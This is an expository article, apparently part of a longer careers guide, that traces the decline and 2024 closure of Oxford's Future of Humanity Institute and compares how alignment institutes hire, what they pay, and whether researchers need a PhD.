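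FHI grew to about 40 staff in the years just before the pandemic, plus interns and visitors. In 2018 it started a Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two years to explore the field, and began funding doctoral students elsewhere in Oxford. Several people who later became prominent in alignment research worked there. Jan Leike later helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training AI models on people's judgements of their answers, and Owain Evans helped create a widely used test of whether models tell the truth.

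Even so, much of the £13.3 million remained unspent. Sandberg blames the faculty's limited capacity to process new hires and, later, its hiring freezes. At the top of Cambridge's current pay scale for research associates, plus 30% for pensions and payroll taxes, £13.3 million would pay for about 40 researchers for five and a half years. FHI also had senior staff and other expenses, so the real number would be lower, but money was no longer what limited its size.

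Small grants could also take a lot of work. Sandberg reports that FHI once needed 308 emails to get a small grant paid into its account within the faculty, after both the funder and the university had approved it. An administrator coined "the Oxford" as a unit for the work of reading and writing 308 emails. That case may not be typical, but Ough found other examples. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter of his 2025 book on people trying to prevent global catastrophes, he reports that a former member of Bostrom's team told him FHI had lost a recruit because the faculty was slow. During the first wave of Covid-19, Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project at FHI and wanted to extend it to the whole world. He had an offer of philanthropic funding, but accepting it through Oxford proved too difficult, partly because he meant to spend it on outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

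University rules also limited the salaries FHI could offer. Bostrom told Ough about a Yale law graduate who began as an unpaid intern and became a junior administrator, a job in which the rules kept pay very low. FHI could attract such people because they cared about its work, but it could not rely on finding enough of them, especially once AI companies began competing for the same researchers.

Senior researchers were harder still to hire, and according to Sandberg it was nearly impossible to appoint one whose discipline belonged to a faculty other than philosophy. He doesn't explain exactly why, but a likely reason is that philosophers aren't well placed to judge a senior computer scientist, while a computer science department has little reason to help create a post in somebody else's institute. A centre that wanted to work on AI safety could therefore take on promising junior researchers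 from technical subjects but struggled to add experienced people who could have supervised them.

### Short contracts and credentials

FHI deliberately used short contracts of two or three years. Sandberg explains that dismissing anyone at the university was practically impossible, so FHI could part with someone who was a poor fit only by letting their contract run out. Short contracts also let FHI take a chance on unusual candidates. He estimates that FHI offered extensions to "maybe about 30%" of the people it hired.

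This figure comes from memory, not personnel records. If it is roughly right, seven in ten left when their first contract ended, but FHI didn't necessarily judge them all unsuitable. Posts on the Research Scholars Programme lasted two years by design, and some contracts must have run out during the freeze. Sandberg thinks the system had the benefit of selecting people who loved the work over those who wanted a career. It must also have deterred some who loved the work but couldn't move to Oxford, perhaps with a family, for a two-year job that probably wouldn't be renewed.

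The policy made FHI flexible, but it may have added to the administrative trouble by overloading a small faculty office. With 40 staff on contracts averaging two and a half years, about 16 contracts would end each year. If FHI extended 30% of them, it would have to fill about 11 vacancies a year to stay the same size, each with its own advertisement, shortlist and panel. These figures are only an illustration, since some staff stayed for many years.

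Sandberg's most serious criticism of the appointment rules is that they made it impossible to hire anyone without a conventional academic background, by which he means a postdoc from an elite university. He thinks this harmed minorities and sometimes practically blocked FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. He advises anyone founding a similar institute to avoid such requirements.

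The effect Sandberg describes is plausible, since a panel that only considers postdocs from a few universities will reproduce those universities' imbalances in its appointments. He doesn't say how many candidates FHI lost this way or which rule excluded them, and nobody has published recruitment records that would settle the matter. "Impossible" is probably too strong for junior posts, since he also describes the young researchers who left after 2020 as a diverse group. Other universities leave more room, at least on paper. Cambridge, for example, accepts equivalent experience. The barrier at FHI may have come as much from the panels' habits as from a written rule.

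### The freeze and the governance team's departure

In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising money. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late that year and says it shocked the staff. But a former staff member told him that in 2019 colleagues had listed a hiring freeze among the threats to the institute in a shared document.

The faculty made occasional exceptions after negotiation, but researchers whose contracts ended were hard to replace. By June 2022 FHI's staff had shrunk back to its 2017 size. All the former staff Ough interviewed believed the freeze and other restrictions were meant to throttle the institute's work. Chris Timpson, the faculty's chair from 2018, declined to comment, so the faculty's reasons remain unknown.

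FHI's largest team, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), left in 2021 to become an independent non-profit. Sandberg writes that it left to escape the faculty's bureaucratic restrictions. Allan Dafoe, an associate professor at Oxford, had come to FHI in 2017 to set up a programme on AI governance, the study of how societies should manage AI, and this programme became GovAI in 2018.

GovAI's 2021 announcement, *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, gave a different cause. The AI company DeepMind had offered Dafoe a senior role. Oxford told him he couldn't hold both jobs, and that GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his appointment there. GovAI chose to become independent. It said it had already considered this, partly because a non-profit would have much lower administrative overhead, and that most of its members worked outside Oxford anyway.

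Both explanations can be true. The job offer explains the timing, and frustration with the faculty would have made leaving more attractive. The announcement was written at the time, while Sandberg was writing about three years later. But GovAI had good reason to be tactful in 2021, because several FHI staff still needed the university's approval to take part in the new organisation.

Ben Garfinkel, who became GovAI's acting director, reported at the end of that year that leaving Oxford had given it more flexibility in hiring, fundraising and choosing its programmes. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, became its fiscal sponsor. GovAI raised $3.8 million and began looking for research fellows, while FHI, its former parent, could barely hire. Garfinkel also thanked Oxford and FHI for giving GovAI "an excellent initial home". Without the university's name, a new team might well have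 struggled to attract its first researchers.

### The closure

FHI's managers asked Open Philanthropy, their largest donor, to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was badly received. The managers also discussed appointing a chief executive so that Bostrom could concentrate on research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics faculty, and leaving the university as GovAI had. None of these plans succeeded. Staff suspected the philosophers of blocking the move to physics, though Ough reports no proof of this. Staff were reluctant to leave Oxford altogether because they valued belonging to it.

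In January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had written to an online mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. In it he claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. He had learned that a critic was about to make the email public, and he posted it with an apology repudiating what he had written. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and barred him from contacting his colleagues or doing any FHI work. Ough was told that the university refused to discuss the institute's future with the remaining staff because that was a matter for the director. In August 2023 a university representative told Bostrom that the university did not consider him a racist and accepted that his apology was sincere, and he returned to work.

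A few months later the faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of the remaining staff at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher there, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who needed him to return his computer. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, the institute attributed the closure to "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty.

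Oxford told the Oxford Times that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research", and that it had decided to close FHI after doing so. It recognised the institute's contribution and said it expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work. It gave Ough the same statement in response to his detailed questions. *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, an article in the student newspaper Cherwell, reports that the university called the decision difficult and thanked the research team. Neither statement gives a reason for the closure. The only specific reason on record comes from Bostrom, who says the university told him it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI.

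### How well Sandberg's account holds up

Sandberg wrote his history of FHI while he was losing his job there. He puts most of the blame on the faculty, but admits that FHI invested too little in university politics and made serious mistakes in how it communicated with the rest of Oxford. He also thinks it was slow to replace its informal habits with proper management as it grew. These admissions make him more credible. But his account of the final years omits Bostrom's suspension, which kept the director away for months while the institute's future was in doubt.

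Ough's history supports many of Sandberg's claims, but it relies heavily on interviews with former FHI staff, so it isn't fully independent. It is more useful for criticisms that Sandberg plays down. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior administrator at FHI, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email and travelled without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges. Each lapse was trivial, but administrators who had to fix the problems of an institute larger than their own office might reasonably have lost patience.

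Bostrom's management drew criticism inside FHI as well. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had designed the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. His resignation letter praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom said it set FHI back administratively by about a year. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that Bostrom's leadership was autocratic and had overridden signs that things were going wrong. She also thought much of FHI's research was poor. A university could also have doubts about the quality of the research, although Oxford has never publicly cited any.

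Neither the scandal over the email nor FHI's links to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and donor to related causes whose business collapsed in late 2022, can explain the start of the decline. The freeze began more than two years before the email became public, and in the meantime GovAI had left and the staff had shrunk. Either scandal could have influenced the final decision in 2023, when the faculty had to choose between rebuilding a damaged institute and letting its contracts run out. Bostrom asked whether the email had played a part, and says the university told him it had not. Oxford hasn't contradicted him, but no publicly known document confirms his account.

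The claim that Oxford lacked the capacity to run FHI is partly convincing. FHI was bigger than the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, and generated an unusual amount of hiring. But in February 2021, during the freeze, the same faculty launched another AI centre, the Institute for Ethics in AI, with a donation from the American financier Stephen Schwarzman. Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the faculty as well. The faculty could evidently take on AI research when it wanted to, so the shortage of capacity must have been at least partly a judgement about whether FHI was worth the effort.

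The evidence fits a long conflict over administration better than a sudden reaction to a scandal. It doesn't show that the faculty set out to destroy FHI, though some staff believed this. Toby Ord, a senior researcher there, said at the farewell gathering that the institute's death had been "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Based on what is public, he may well be right.

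### Other university centres

FHI's fate is unusual for a university centre, but not unique. The table compares FHI with five other centres that study AI or catastrophic risk.

| Centre | University | Opened | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | Oxford | 2005 | Closed in April 2024 |
| CSER | Cambridge | 2012 | Open and hiring |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | Berkeley | 2016 | Open |
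| CFI | Cambridge | 2016 | Open and hiring |
| Global Priorities Institute (GPI) | Oxford | 2018 | Closed in July 2025 |
| Institute for Ethics in AI | Oxford | 2021 | Open |

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) is the most revealing comparison with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) because it belonged to the same faculty but behaved much more conventionally. Its philosophers, economists and psychologists studied how to do the most good, and published widely in academic journals. It also prepared young economists for doctorates, and its *History of GPI* lists Stanford, MIT and Chicago among the places they went. Before GPI closed, Ough cited it as proof that such an institute could survive the faculty's bureaucracy, but it lasted seven years, compared with FHI's nineteen.

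GPI has given no public reason for closing, so the closure can't be counted as further evidence against the faculty. GPI may have run short of money, or its leaders may have decided to move on to other work. But the closure shows that respectable academic work doesn't guarantee a centre's survival.

GPI also provides a partial counterexample to Sandberg's claim about senior hires. Its second director, the economist Eva Vivalt, explained in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she took leave from the University of Toronto to do the job and would still return there in the autumn to teach. The philosophy faculty could therefore make a senior appointment from another discipline, at least when another university kept the person's permanent post open. Few researchers have an employer willing to do that. GPI also had help with administration. Open Philanthropy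 gave £2.4 million towards its operating costs, partly through a charity.

The Institute for Ethics in AI has lasted in the same faculty, and it covers safety and governance among other subjects. According to its *About the Institute*, it hopes to do for AI what philosophers did for medical ethics forty years ago. Philosophers can easily judge candidates for that kind of work, but the institute offers little to someone who wants to run experiments on AI models.

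CSER resembles FHI most closely in its subject. Ó hÉigeartaigh helped create it while working for FHI and became its founding executive director, so he knew what had gone wrong in Oxford. CSER and CFI now share an Institute for Technology and Humanity, so neither has to fit into a department built around a single discipline. CSER also takes part in conventional publicly funded research, such as the project described in the University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026), which is funded by UK Research and Innovation, the government's main research funding body. CHAI's position is different because its founder, Stuart Russell, is a professor of computer science, the subject in which most of its researchers work.

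A centre may last longer when its host understands its subject and its leader has standing there, but six centres are too few to establish this, and they also differ in money, leadership and luck. The surviving centres also do somewhat different work. CSER's AI team studies misuse of AI, develops scenarios for its long-term effects and recommends responsible practices, according to the University of Cambridge's *Research Associate in AI risk and foresight (Fixed Term)*. Of the centres still open, only CHAI focuses mainly on technical alignment research.

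Research can continue after the centre where it began closes. Lucius Caviola worked on digital minds at GPI and now leads the Cambridge project on the same subject. In 2026, the year after GPI closed, he could hire a postdoc for the project, though only for two years and on Cambridge's usual pay scale.

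## How does an independent institute choose whom to hire?

Most independent institutes judge applicants by a sample of their work, because they have no personnel office to set grades and no outside panel member to convince. Applicants first take a test based on the job's tasks, and those who do well come in for a trial, which can last a day or several weeks. MIRI was using a looser version of this method about ten years ago, before most of today's institutes existed.

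### How MIRI found its early researchers

Malo Bourgon, who now runs MIRI, described how it chooses whom to hire in an interview he gave while he was a program management analyst there. He joined in 2012, according to MIRI's *Malo Bourgon*, and was chief operating officer by October 2016 (MIRI, 2016). The interview mentions an online research forum that MIRI opened in 2015, so it must date from that year or the first part of 2016.

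A would-be researcher started with MIRI's research guide, picked the problem that looked most interesting and found a textbook on the mathematics behind it. Bourgon thought it was a good sign if someone understood one problem properly, and a better one if they could add an idea of their own. They could post that idea on the forum, ask MIRI for help with a related thesis, or join a MIRIx workshop, a study group that volunteers ran in their own city. MIRI paid the group's expenses and noticed people who did well there.

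The next step was a workshop that MIRI itself ran in the San Francisco Bay Area. MIRI paid for everything, including international flights, and its researchers got to know the visitors there. Hardly anyone got a research job without attending one. If the workshop went well, the visitor might work part-time for MIRI as a contractor, remotely or in the office. If both sides were still interested, the contractor could join the staff.

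Bourgon said that going further in academia would naturally teach a candidate more mathematics but "absolutely isn't necessary". The hiring method probably still favoured people with strong academic records. The interviewer had heard from someone else that being among the best in one's year in a quantitative subject at a top university was a good reason to try.

MIRI's hiring process was also slow, and it didn't depend on a vacancy. The research team had just doubled and MIRI wasn't looking for anyone new for the next six months, but Bourgon still encouraged people to start on the problems. He considered good researchers very hard to replace. When asked how large a yearly donation would make up for losing one, he said hundreds of thousands of dollars, or even millions, depending on the person.

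### Tests and trials at today's institutes

Institutes now publish their hiring steps, and a candidate can finish them in far less time than MIRI's early recruits needed. METR uses some or all of the steps listed on its *Careers* page: a coding test, one or more take-home tasks, technical and behavioural interviews, and a trial of about two days in its office. It pays candidates for the tasks and the trial where visa and other rules allow. METR told applicants in *Member of Technical Staff, Research* (March 2026) that it judges them "primarily through work tests" and can be flexible about the trial.

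FAR.AI gives candidates a 72-minute programming assessment and two interviews with its technical staff. Those who pass do a paid trial of up to a week, according to the August 2026 version of FAR.AI's *Research Scientist*.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on mathematical ways of explaining what a neural network is doing. For theoretical posts, ARC's *Researcher (expression of interest)* describes a three-hour test of mathematics and computer science puzzles, a half-hour phone call and a day in the office. Successful candidates may then get a visiting post of one to three months, and ARC expects to keep a third to a half of its visitors. It offers permanent jobs immediately only to people whose research record is easy for others to assess, so unconventional candidates can get in but usually have to accept a longer trial.

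Trials have become shorter elsewhere. METR (2026) still describes an ideal trial of one to four weeks in a general application form from January 2023. The April 2026 version of FAR.AI's *Research Scientist* gave a trial of one to two weeks, and the version from four months later set a limit of one week. Neither institute explains the change. One likely reason is that a strong candidate who has a job or a company offer won't give up a month to find out whether an institute wants them.

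### What the institutes ask for

METR lists no degree requirement for its main research post. It wants people who have done machine learning research and can build software that others can maintain. When it advertised a more senior job, *Research Stream Lead*, in late 2025, METR invited applicants to show public research, writing or code, or an outstanding achievement elsewhere, such as founding a successful startup. These jobs are still not easy to get. METR wanted at least eight years of professional experience from the engineer who would run its cloud computing.

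FAR.AI's requirements are the closest to a university's. Its list of what a scientist "may have" includes a PhD or several years of research experience, but it also says it likes unconventional backgrounds. Redwood Research asks for a deep interest in AI safety and, for technical jobs, experience with machine learning and software. It suggests that people looking for a fellowship apply to MATS or Astra, a similar programme at Constellation.

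MIRI's current openings are in AI governance, following its move away from technical research. For the role of *Technical Governance Researcher*, MIRI has no formal degree requirement but prefers people with a strong background in AI safety. Candidates must broadly share MIRI's values and be willing to work towards its goals, including an "Off Switch" for AI.

Redwood's salary range in the table comes from the 80,000 Hours job board entry *Redwood Research*, and FAR.AI's comes from the June 2026 copy of *Research Scientist*. The other ranges come from the institutes' own advertisements.

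| Institute and post | Stated requirements | Selection steps | Salary | Place | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, member of technical staff | Experience in machine learning research and software engineering | Coding test, take-home tasks, interviews, trial of about 2 days | $285,548–$503,116 | Berkeley, 3–5 days a week in the office | June–November 2026 |
| FAR.AI, research scientist | PhD or several years of research experience | 72-minute test, two interviews, trial of up to 1 week | $120,000–$190,000 | Berkeley, Singapore or remote | June–August 2026 |
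| Alignment Research Center, researcher | Background in theory, or in theory and machine learning; no research record needed | 3-hour test, phone call, day in the office; often a visiting post of 1–3 months | $150,000–$400,000 | Berkeley | 2025 |
| Redwood Research, empirical researcher | Interest in AI safety; machine learning and software experience | Not listed | $350,000–$850,000 | San Francisco Bay Area | November 2026 |
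| MIRI, technical governance researcher | No formal degree; strong background in AI safety preferred | Not listed | $120,000–$200,000 | Berkeley preferred | June 2026 |

These are advertised salary ranges, so they don't show what a typical employee earns. METR will consider paying exceptional researchers well above its range. ARC, which had four permanent staff at the time, paused hiring in April 2025 and expected to reopen it that August.

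### Why some institutes pay like companies

Anthropic offered $350,000 to $500,000 for alignment research in its job listing *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. Redwood's range starts at the same figure and goes $350,000 higher. METR's top salary is roughly the same as Anthropic's, but its lowest is about $64,000 less. The highest salaries FAR.AI and MIRI advertise are well below Anthropic's lowest. All of them pay much better than universities. Even MIRI's lowest salary is about twice the top of Cambridge's postdoc scale, although MIRI is in Berkeley, which is an expensive place to live.

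On top of salary, Anthropic gives employees equity, a stake in the company that can become worth more than their pay. A charity can't offer this because it has no shares. METR acknowledged the difference in its 2023 form by calling its pay competitive with technology jobs in the area "excluding equity".

The pay gap between institutes has widened in the past few years. In 2024 METR offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000, and the bottom of its range has since risen by about 80%. Redwood Research typically paid $100,000 to $170,000 when it ran Constellation. FAR.AI's salaries have risen much less than METR's. Its *Research Engineer (Expression of Interest)* (2022) offered $80,000 to $175,000, and its more recent *Research Engineer* offers $100,000 to $190,000.

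The institutes don't explain these differences in any detail, but the work probably accounts for some of them. METR and Redwood need people who can run difficult experiments on the most capable AI models, and the companies that build those models want the same people. METR now promises salaries "competitive with top AI labs". A governance researcher at MIRI spends most days reading, writing and meeting people, and is more likely to have a rival offer from a think tank.

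Some institutes also have far more money per employee than others. Twenty researchers at $600,000, the middle of Redwood's range, would cost $12 million a year before benefits and payroll taxes. That is about a third of what Coefficient Giving has committed to give Redwood in each of two years. The $2.3 million that MIRI projected for research in 2026 would pay fewer than four people at that rate. FAR.AI's largest reported grant comes to about $240,000 a year for each of its 40 or so staff, and FAR.AI also has to pay for computing, events and rent.

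FAR.AI can recruit at lower salaries partly because it hires in most countries, where $120,000 may buy much more than in California. MIRI instead aims to pay everyone a "comfortable living wage", enough to feel fairly paid and concentrate on the work. It has kept pay moderate for some time. In 2020, when MIRI had about 30 employees, a reader calculated a compensation cost of $182,000 per employee, and Malo Bourgon replied that this was an overestimate.

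For $1 million a year in salaries, an institute could hire six people at the middle of FAR.AI's range but only two at the middle of METR's. The higher salary is worth paying only if it attracts much better researchers. In *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, Schmidt and Hunter (1998) estimated that in professional and managerial jobs, someone better than 84% of their colleagues produces about 48% more than the average. By that measure, six average researchers would easily outproduce two very good ones. But research output probably varies far more than output in most professions, and an institute saves little by paying less if the people it trains soon leave for a company.

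### Contracts and job security

A postdoc job has a fixed end date, and universities rarely dismiss postdocs before it. Most American institutes offer employment with no end date, but an employer in California can normally dismiss someone at any time without giving a reason. Company employees have the same weak legal protection, but their employer doesn't depend on a donor renewing a grant.

Some institute researchers are contractors rather than employees. Timaeus, which uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to study how AI models develop, hired researchers on hourly contracts in January 2026. Its *Research Scientist and Research Engineer Roles* listed pay of $50 to $100 an hour, which Timaeus calculated from salaries of $80,000 to $160,000 plus about 30%. At 40 hours a week for a full year, $100 an hour comes to $208,000, but contractors usually have to pay for their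 own holidays and insurance out of that. Timaeus has since offered ordinary employment as an alternative.

FAR.AI employs its staff directly in the United States and Singapore. Elsewhere it hires people as contractors or through an "employer of record", a firm that formally employs someone on another organisation's behalf and handles the local payroll. METR's benefits are closer to a large company's and include 21 weeks of parental leave and matching pension contributions of up to 8% of salary.

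### How well tests and interviews predict performance

Psychologists have spent about a century studying which hiring methods work. They measure a method's validity by the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. A validity of 0 means the scores don't predict performance at all, and 1 would mean they predict it perfectly.

Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary of this research became the standard reference. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues lowered many of its figures in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022) and discussed what this meant for employers in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023). Validity also varies between workplaces, so the last column gives the value that a method should exceed in nine settings out of ten.

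| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Exceeded in 9 of 10 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| Job tryout | 0.44 | – | – |
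| Years of education | 0.10 | – | – |

Most of the revision concerns a statistical correction. An employer can only observe the performance of people it hired, and if it hired them for their high test scores, those scores are bunched together. Bunching makes the correlation between scores and performance look weaker than it would be among all applicants, so researchers scale it up. They had estimated this correction from studies that tested applicants, then applied it to every study. But in about 80% of studies, the people taking the test already had the job and had usually been hired on some other basis. Their scores were hardly bunched, so the correction overstated how well the tests predict performance.

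Schmidt and Hunter could not apply that correction to the figure for work samples, so the fall in that figure must have another cause, presumably newer studies.

Other psychologists, Oh, Le and Roth, objected that existing employees' scores can be bunched together too. Sackett and colleagues agreed that this happens, but only when the employer hired about one applicant in ten or fewer, using a method that correlates above 0.70 with the test. They thought it implausible that the average study met both conditions. An alignment institute might well meet the first, so if METR compared its own employees' test scores with their work, it could underestimate how useful the test was.

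The revised figures support using work tests, but not relying on them alone. A structured interview, in which every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewer scores each answer, predicts performance somewhat better on average. An informal conversation predicts it less than half as well as a structured interview. Combining methods also helps. Sackett and colleagues estimate a validity of 0.61 for six common methods combined, although work samples weren't among the six.

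Schmidt and Hunter give a formula for what a better method is worth:

increase in output = difference in validity × spread of output × average score of those hired

Suppose an institute hires the top-scoring one in twenty applicants. If scores follow a bell curve, the people it hires will average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean. Replacing an unstructured interview with a work sample raises the validity (the correlation between scores and job performance) from 0.19 to 0.33, a difference of 0.14. If the standard deviation of output is 48% of the average, each person hired would produce about 14% more (0.14 × 48% × 2.06). This assumes that research output varies as much as other professional work, and that everyone who gets an offer accepts it.

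Years of education predict very little, but this doesn't mean education is useless. The figure of 0.10 comes from comparing people applying for the same job, who tend to have similar schooling. Schmidt and Hunter report that education and mental ability correlate at about 0.55 in the general population. The 0.10 figure also reflects only the number of years, and someone who spent five years learning to do research may differ from someone who spent them in lectures.

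METR's two-day trial is a long work sample, unlike the job tryouts that have a validity of 0.44. In the tryout studies, employers hired people with little screening, watched them for six to eight months and dismissed those who fell short. Schmidt and Hunter warn that this is expensive, and that supervisors gradually lower their standards because they dislike dismissing people. ARC's visiting posts are the nearest equivalent, but they end unless ARC makes an offer, so nobody has to dismiss a visitor who is a poor fit.

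Work samples have a more serious limitation in this field, because they suit only people who already know how to do the job. A mathematician who has never trained an AI model may fail METR's coding test but could learn the skills it tests within a few months. ARC's puzzles are closer to a test of general ability, which Schmidt and Hunter found to be the best predictor of how much people learn in training.

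It is also hard to know how well these averages apply to a particular institute's test. *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* (2023), a commentary on the revision, points out that employers can use an interview or work sample to measure almost any skill. Many of the older studies covered trades such as welding and carpentry, and the research predates AI systems that can complete much of a take-home coding test. No institute appears to have published a comparison of its test scores with what its researchers later achieved.

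### What the informal method costs

Tests and trials take up a lot of a candidate's time. FAR.AI's process can take about 43 hours, nearly all of them spent on the trial. FAR.AI pays for the trial, but someone with a full-time job would still have to use a week's leave, and may not want to tell their employer why. MIRI's early recruits had to do months of unpaid study, which only some people could afford.

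Assessing candidates is also a burden on small institutes. METR had about 20 staff when it advertised for its first dedicated recruiter (*Technical Recruiter*), and even with a recruiter, researchers have to judge the technical work. If ARC hires a third to a half of its visitors, it has to host two or three for each hire. Each visit lasts up to three months, so one hire could require nine months of supervision from a team of four. Institutes save time by not replying to many applicants. METR tells people who fill in its general form that it may not read their answers for some time and might get in touch a year later.

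Applicants also have less protection against favouritism than at a university, because an institute's director can hire a friend if the board doesn't object. This is more likely to matter because the field is small. ARC, METR and Redwood have shared an office, for example, so a candidate for one may already know the people marking the test well. MIRI's early method depended on its staff getting to know people, which worked against anyone too shy or too far away to be noticed.

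The law only partly protects applicants from discrimination. Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work, covers employers with 15 or more staff, and the median institute in McAleese's list has five. California's law covers employers with five or more.

An institute can adopt stricter procedures voluntarily. Rethink Priorities, a donor-funded research organisation, publishes what it will score at each stage. For one senior post, its *Our Hiring Process* describes written answers, samples of past work and a five-hour task modelled on the job. A director who has announced the scoring in advance will find it harder to justify choosing a friend with a lower mark. Hiding candidates' names from the markers would also help, but that is impossible in a trial where everyone works in the same room.

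Even a test that is marked fairly can produce unequal results. In American data collected by Sackett and colleagues, white people scored on average 0.67 standard deviations higher than Black people on work samples, compared with 0.23 in structured interviews. The data don't cover AI researchers, but they are another reason for institutes to combine tests with structured interviews.

Some institutes also select for opinions. MIRI reasonably wants governance staff who support its policy goals, since much of their job is explaining those goals to officials. In technical research, the same preference could exclude people who would question an institute's assumptions. ARC, by contrast, says it welcomes mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists who have never worked on alignment.

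## Does an alignment researcher need a PhD?

Most jobs at independent institutes do not require a PhD, but a lasting career at a university nearly always does. Experienced people in the field disagree about whether a doctorate makes someone better at the work.

### Which jobs require a doctorate

Few institutes require a degree in their job advertisements, but universities usually require a doctorate for a postdoc and always require one for a professorship. 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety technical research*, which also covers companies, says that some technical safety jobs require a PhD but many don't.

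Employers that don't ask for a degree need some other sign of ability, and the guide quotes two. Google DeepMind's safety team said it would probably interview an aspiring research engineer who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted someone who could, with a few weeks' work, add a complex feature to a major machine learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. AI systems can now do much of this work, so passing either test is probably weaker evidence of ability than it used to be.

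Getting into a good doctoral programme takes similar preparation to getting a research job. 80,000 Hours estimates that an applicant to one of the top 20 machine learning programmes needs something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference. Someone who already has both may be able to get a job without a doctorate.

### How many researchers have one

Few people have counted degrees in this field, and the counts that exist are small and several years old.

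| Employer | Group | Finding | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24 technical staff | 12 had a PhD | About 2021 |
| MIRI | 11 research staff | 5 had at least started a PhD | About 2022 |
| Redwood Research | 8 research staff | 1 had at least started a PhD | About 2022 |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Research staff | Half had at least started a PhD | About 2022 |

An Anthropic employee made the first count, which covered all technical staff, not only those working on safety. The other three come from someone who looked up researchers on the institutes' websites and LinkedIn in response to a set of interviews. Nearly every safety researcher in those interviews had finished a doctorate, was doing one or had dropped out of one. The interviews and the count don't necessarily conflict, since an interviewer who approaches well-known researchers may find a higher share of PhDs than among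 all staff.

Anthropic's early staff held 12 doctorates: nine in physics, two in philosophy and one in biology. None was in machine learning, though Anthropic hired two people with machine learning PhDs soon afterwards. The early staff had evidently learned machine learning some other way, so any benefit from their doctorates was more general. The employee who counted the doctorates thought Anthropic was unusual and warned against applying its figures to the whole field.

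These counts are too old to describe the field in 2026. MIRI has largely left technical research, and Anthropic's staff has grown many times over. There seems to be no comparable count for the safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. In university groups, the answer is partly a matter of definition, since most of the researchers are professors, postdocs or PhD students.

Doctorates seem to be much more common among people who lead research. 80,000 Hours says that the "vast majority" of research leads have one, although it gives no figure. The best-known exception is Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic and has no degree. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, an essay by someone who quit a doctorate in technical AI safety in Germany, adds that the head of Google's interpretability team has no graduate degree. These examples show that people can lead research without a doctorate,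 but nobody knows how many tried and failed. The high share of doctorates among current leads is also weak evidence that the training itself helps. Many of them started out when there were few other places to learn, and people who get into doctoral programmes are probably promising to begin with.

### The case for a doctorate

*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (2024), by FAR.AI founder Adam Gleave, makes the most detailed argument for a doctorate. Gleave limits the claim to people who want to become research leads, meaning those who come up with research ideas, choose between them and decide what to do about the results. He thinks the field is short of such people. Many who want to become research leads take engineering jobs or work alone instead of doing a PhD, and he considers both much worse preparation.

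His main reason is that a student gets feedback quickly. Testing an idea can easily take six months, so someone working alone can test about two a year. An experienced supervisor can often tell within minutes that an idea is unpromising, and explain why. A student who brings one idea a week therefore gets about 50 judgements a year. The supervisor will sometimes be wrong, but a student who learns to predict what several good researchers would say gradually develops what people in the field call research taste.

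Gleave thinks jobs outside a PhD rarely offer both good mentorship and the freedom to choose a research topic. In his view, institutes such as Redwood, METR and ARC often already have a research agenda, and their staff may be too junior to mentor anyone well. Independent researchers can choose their own topics but have to find a mentor willing to give them time, and Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour every other week. A doctoral student can count on some supervision and three to five years of funding, which is long enough to try two or more risky ideas.

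He also values the more routine parts of the training. Students learn to compare a new method with a sensible baseline, repeat an experiment with different random starting points and report how uncertain the result is. Gleave says these steps are remarkably often missing from safety research by people who have neither done a PhD nor worked closely with an experienced researcher. Academics in natural language processing have a related complaint, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* (2025). They say that newcomers to interpretability ignore the published literature and so reinvent existing methods. (Transformer is a news site about AI whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of the field.)

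In 2022, about a year after becoming an assistant professor at Cambridge, David Krueger wrote that academia was still the best place to train people quickly and give them credentials. He expected safety research to become a good career move for academics within about five years. He also thought that work written to academic standards was much more valuable, partly because other machine learning researchers could then use it.

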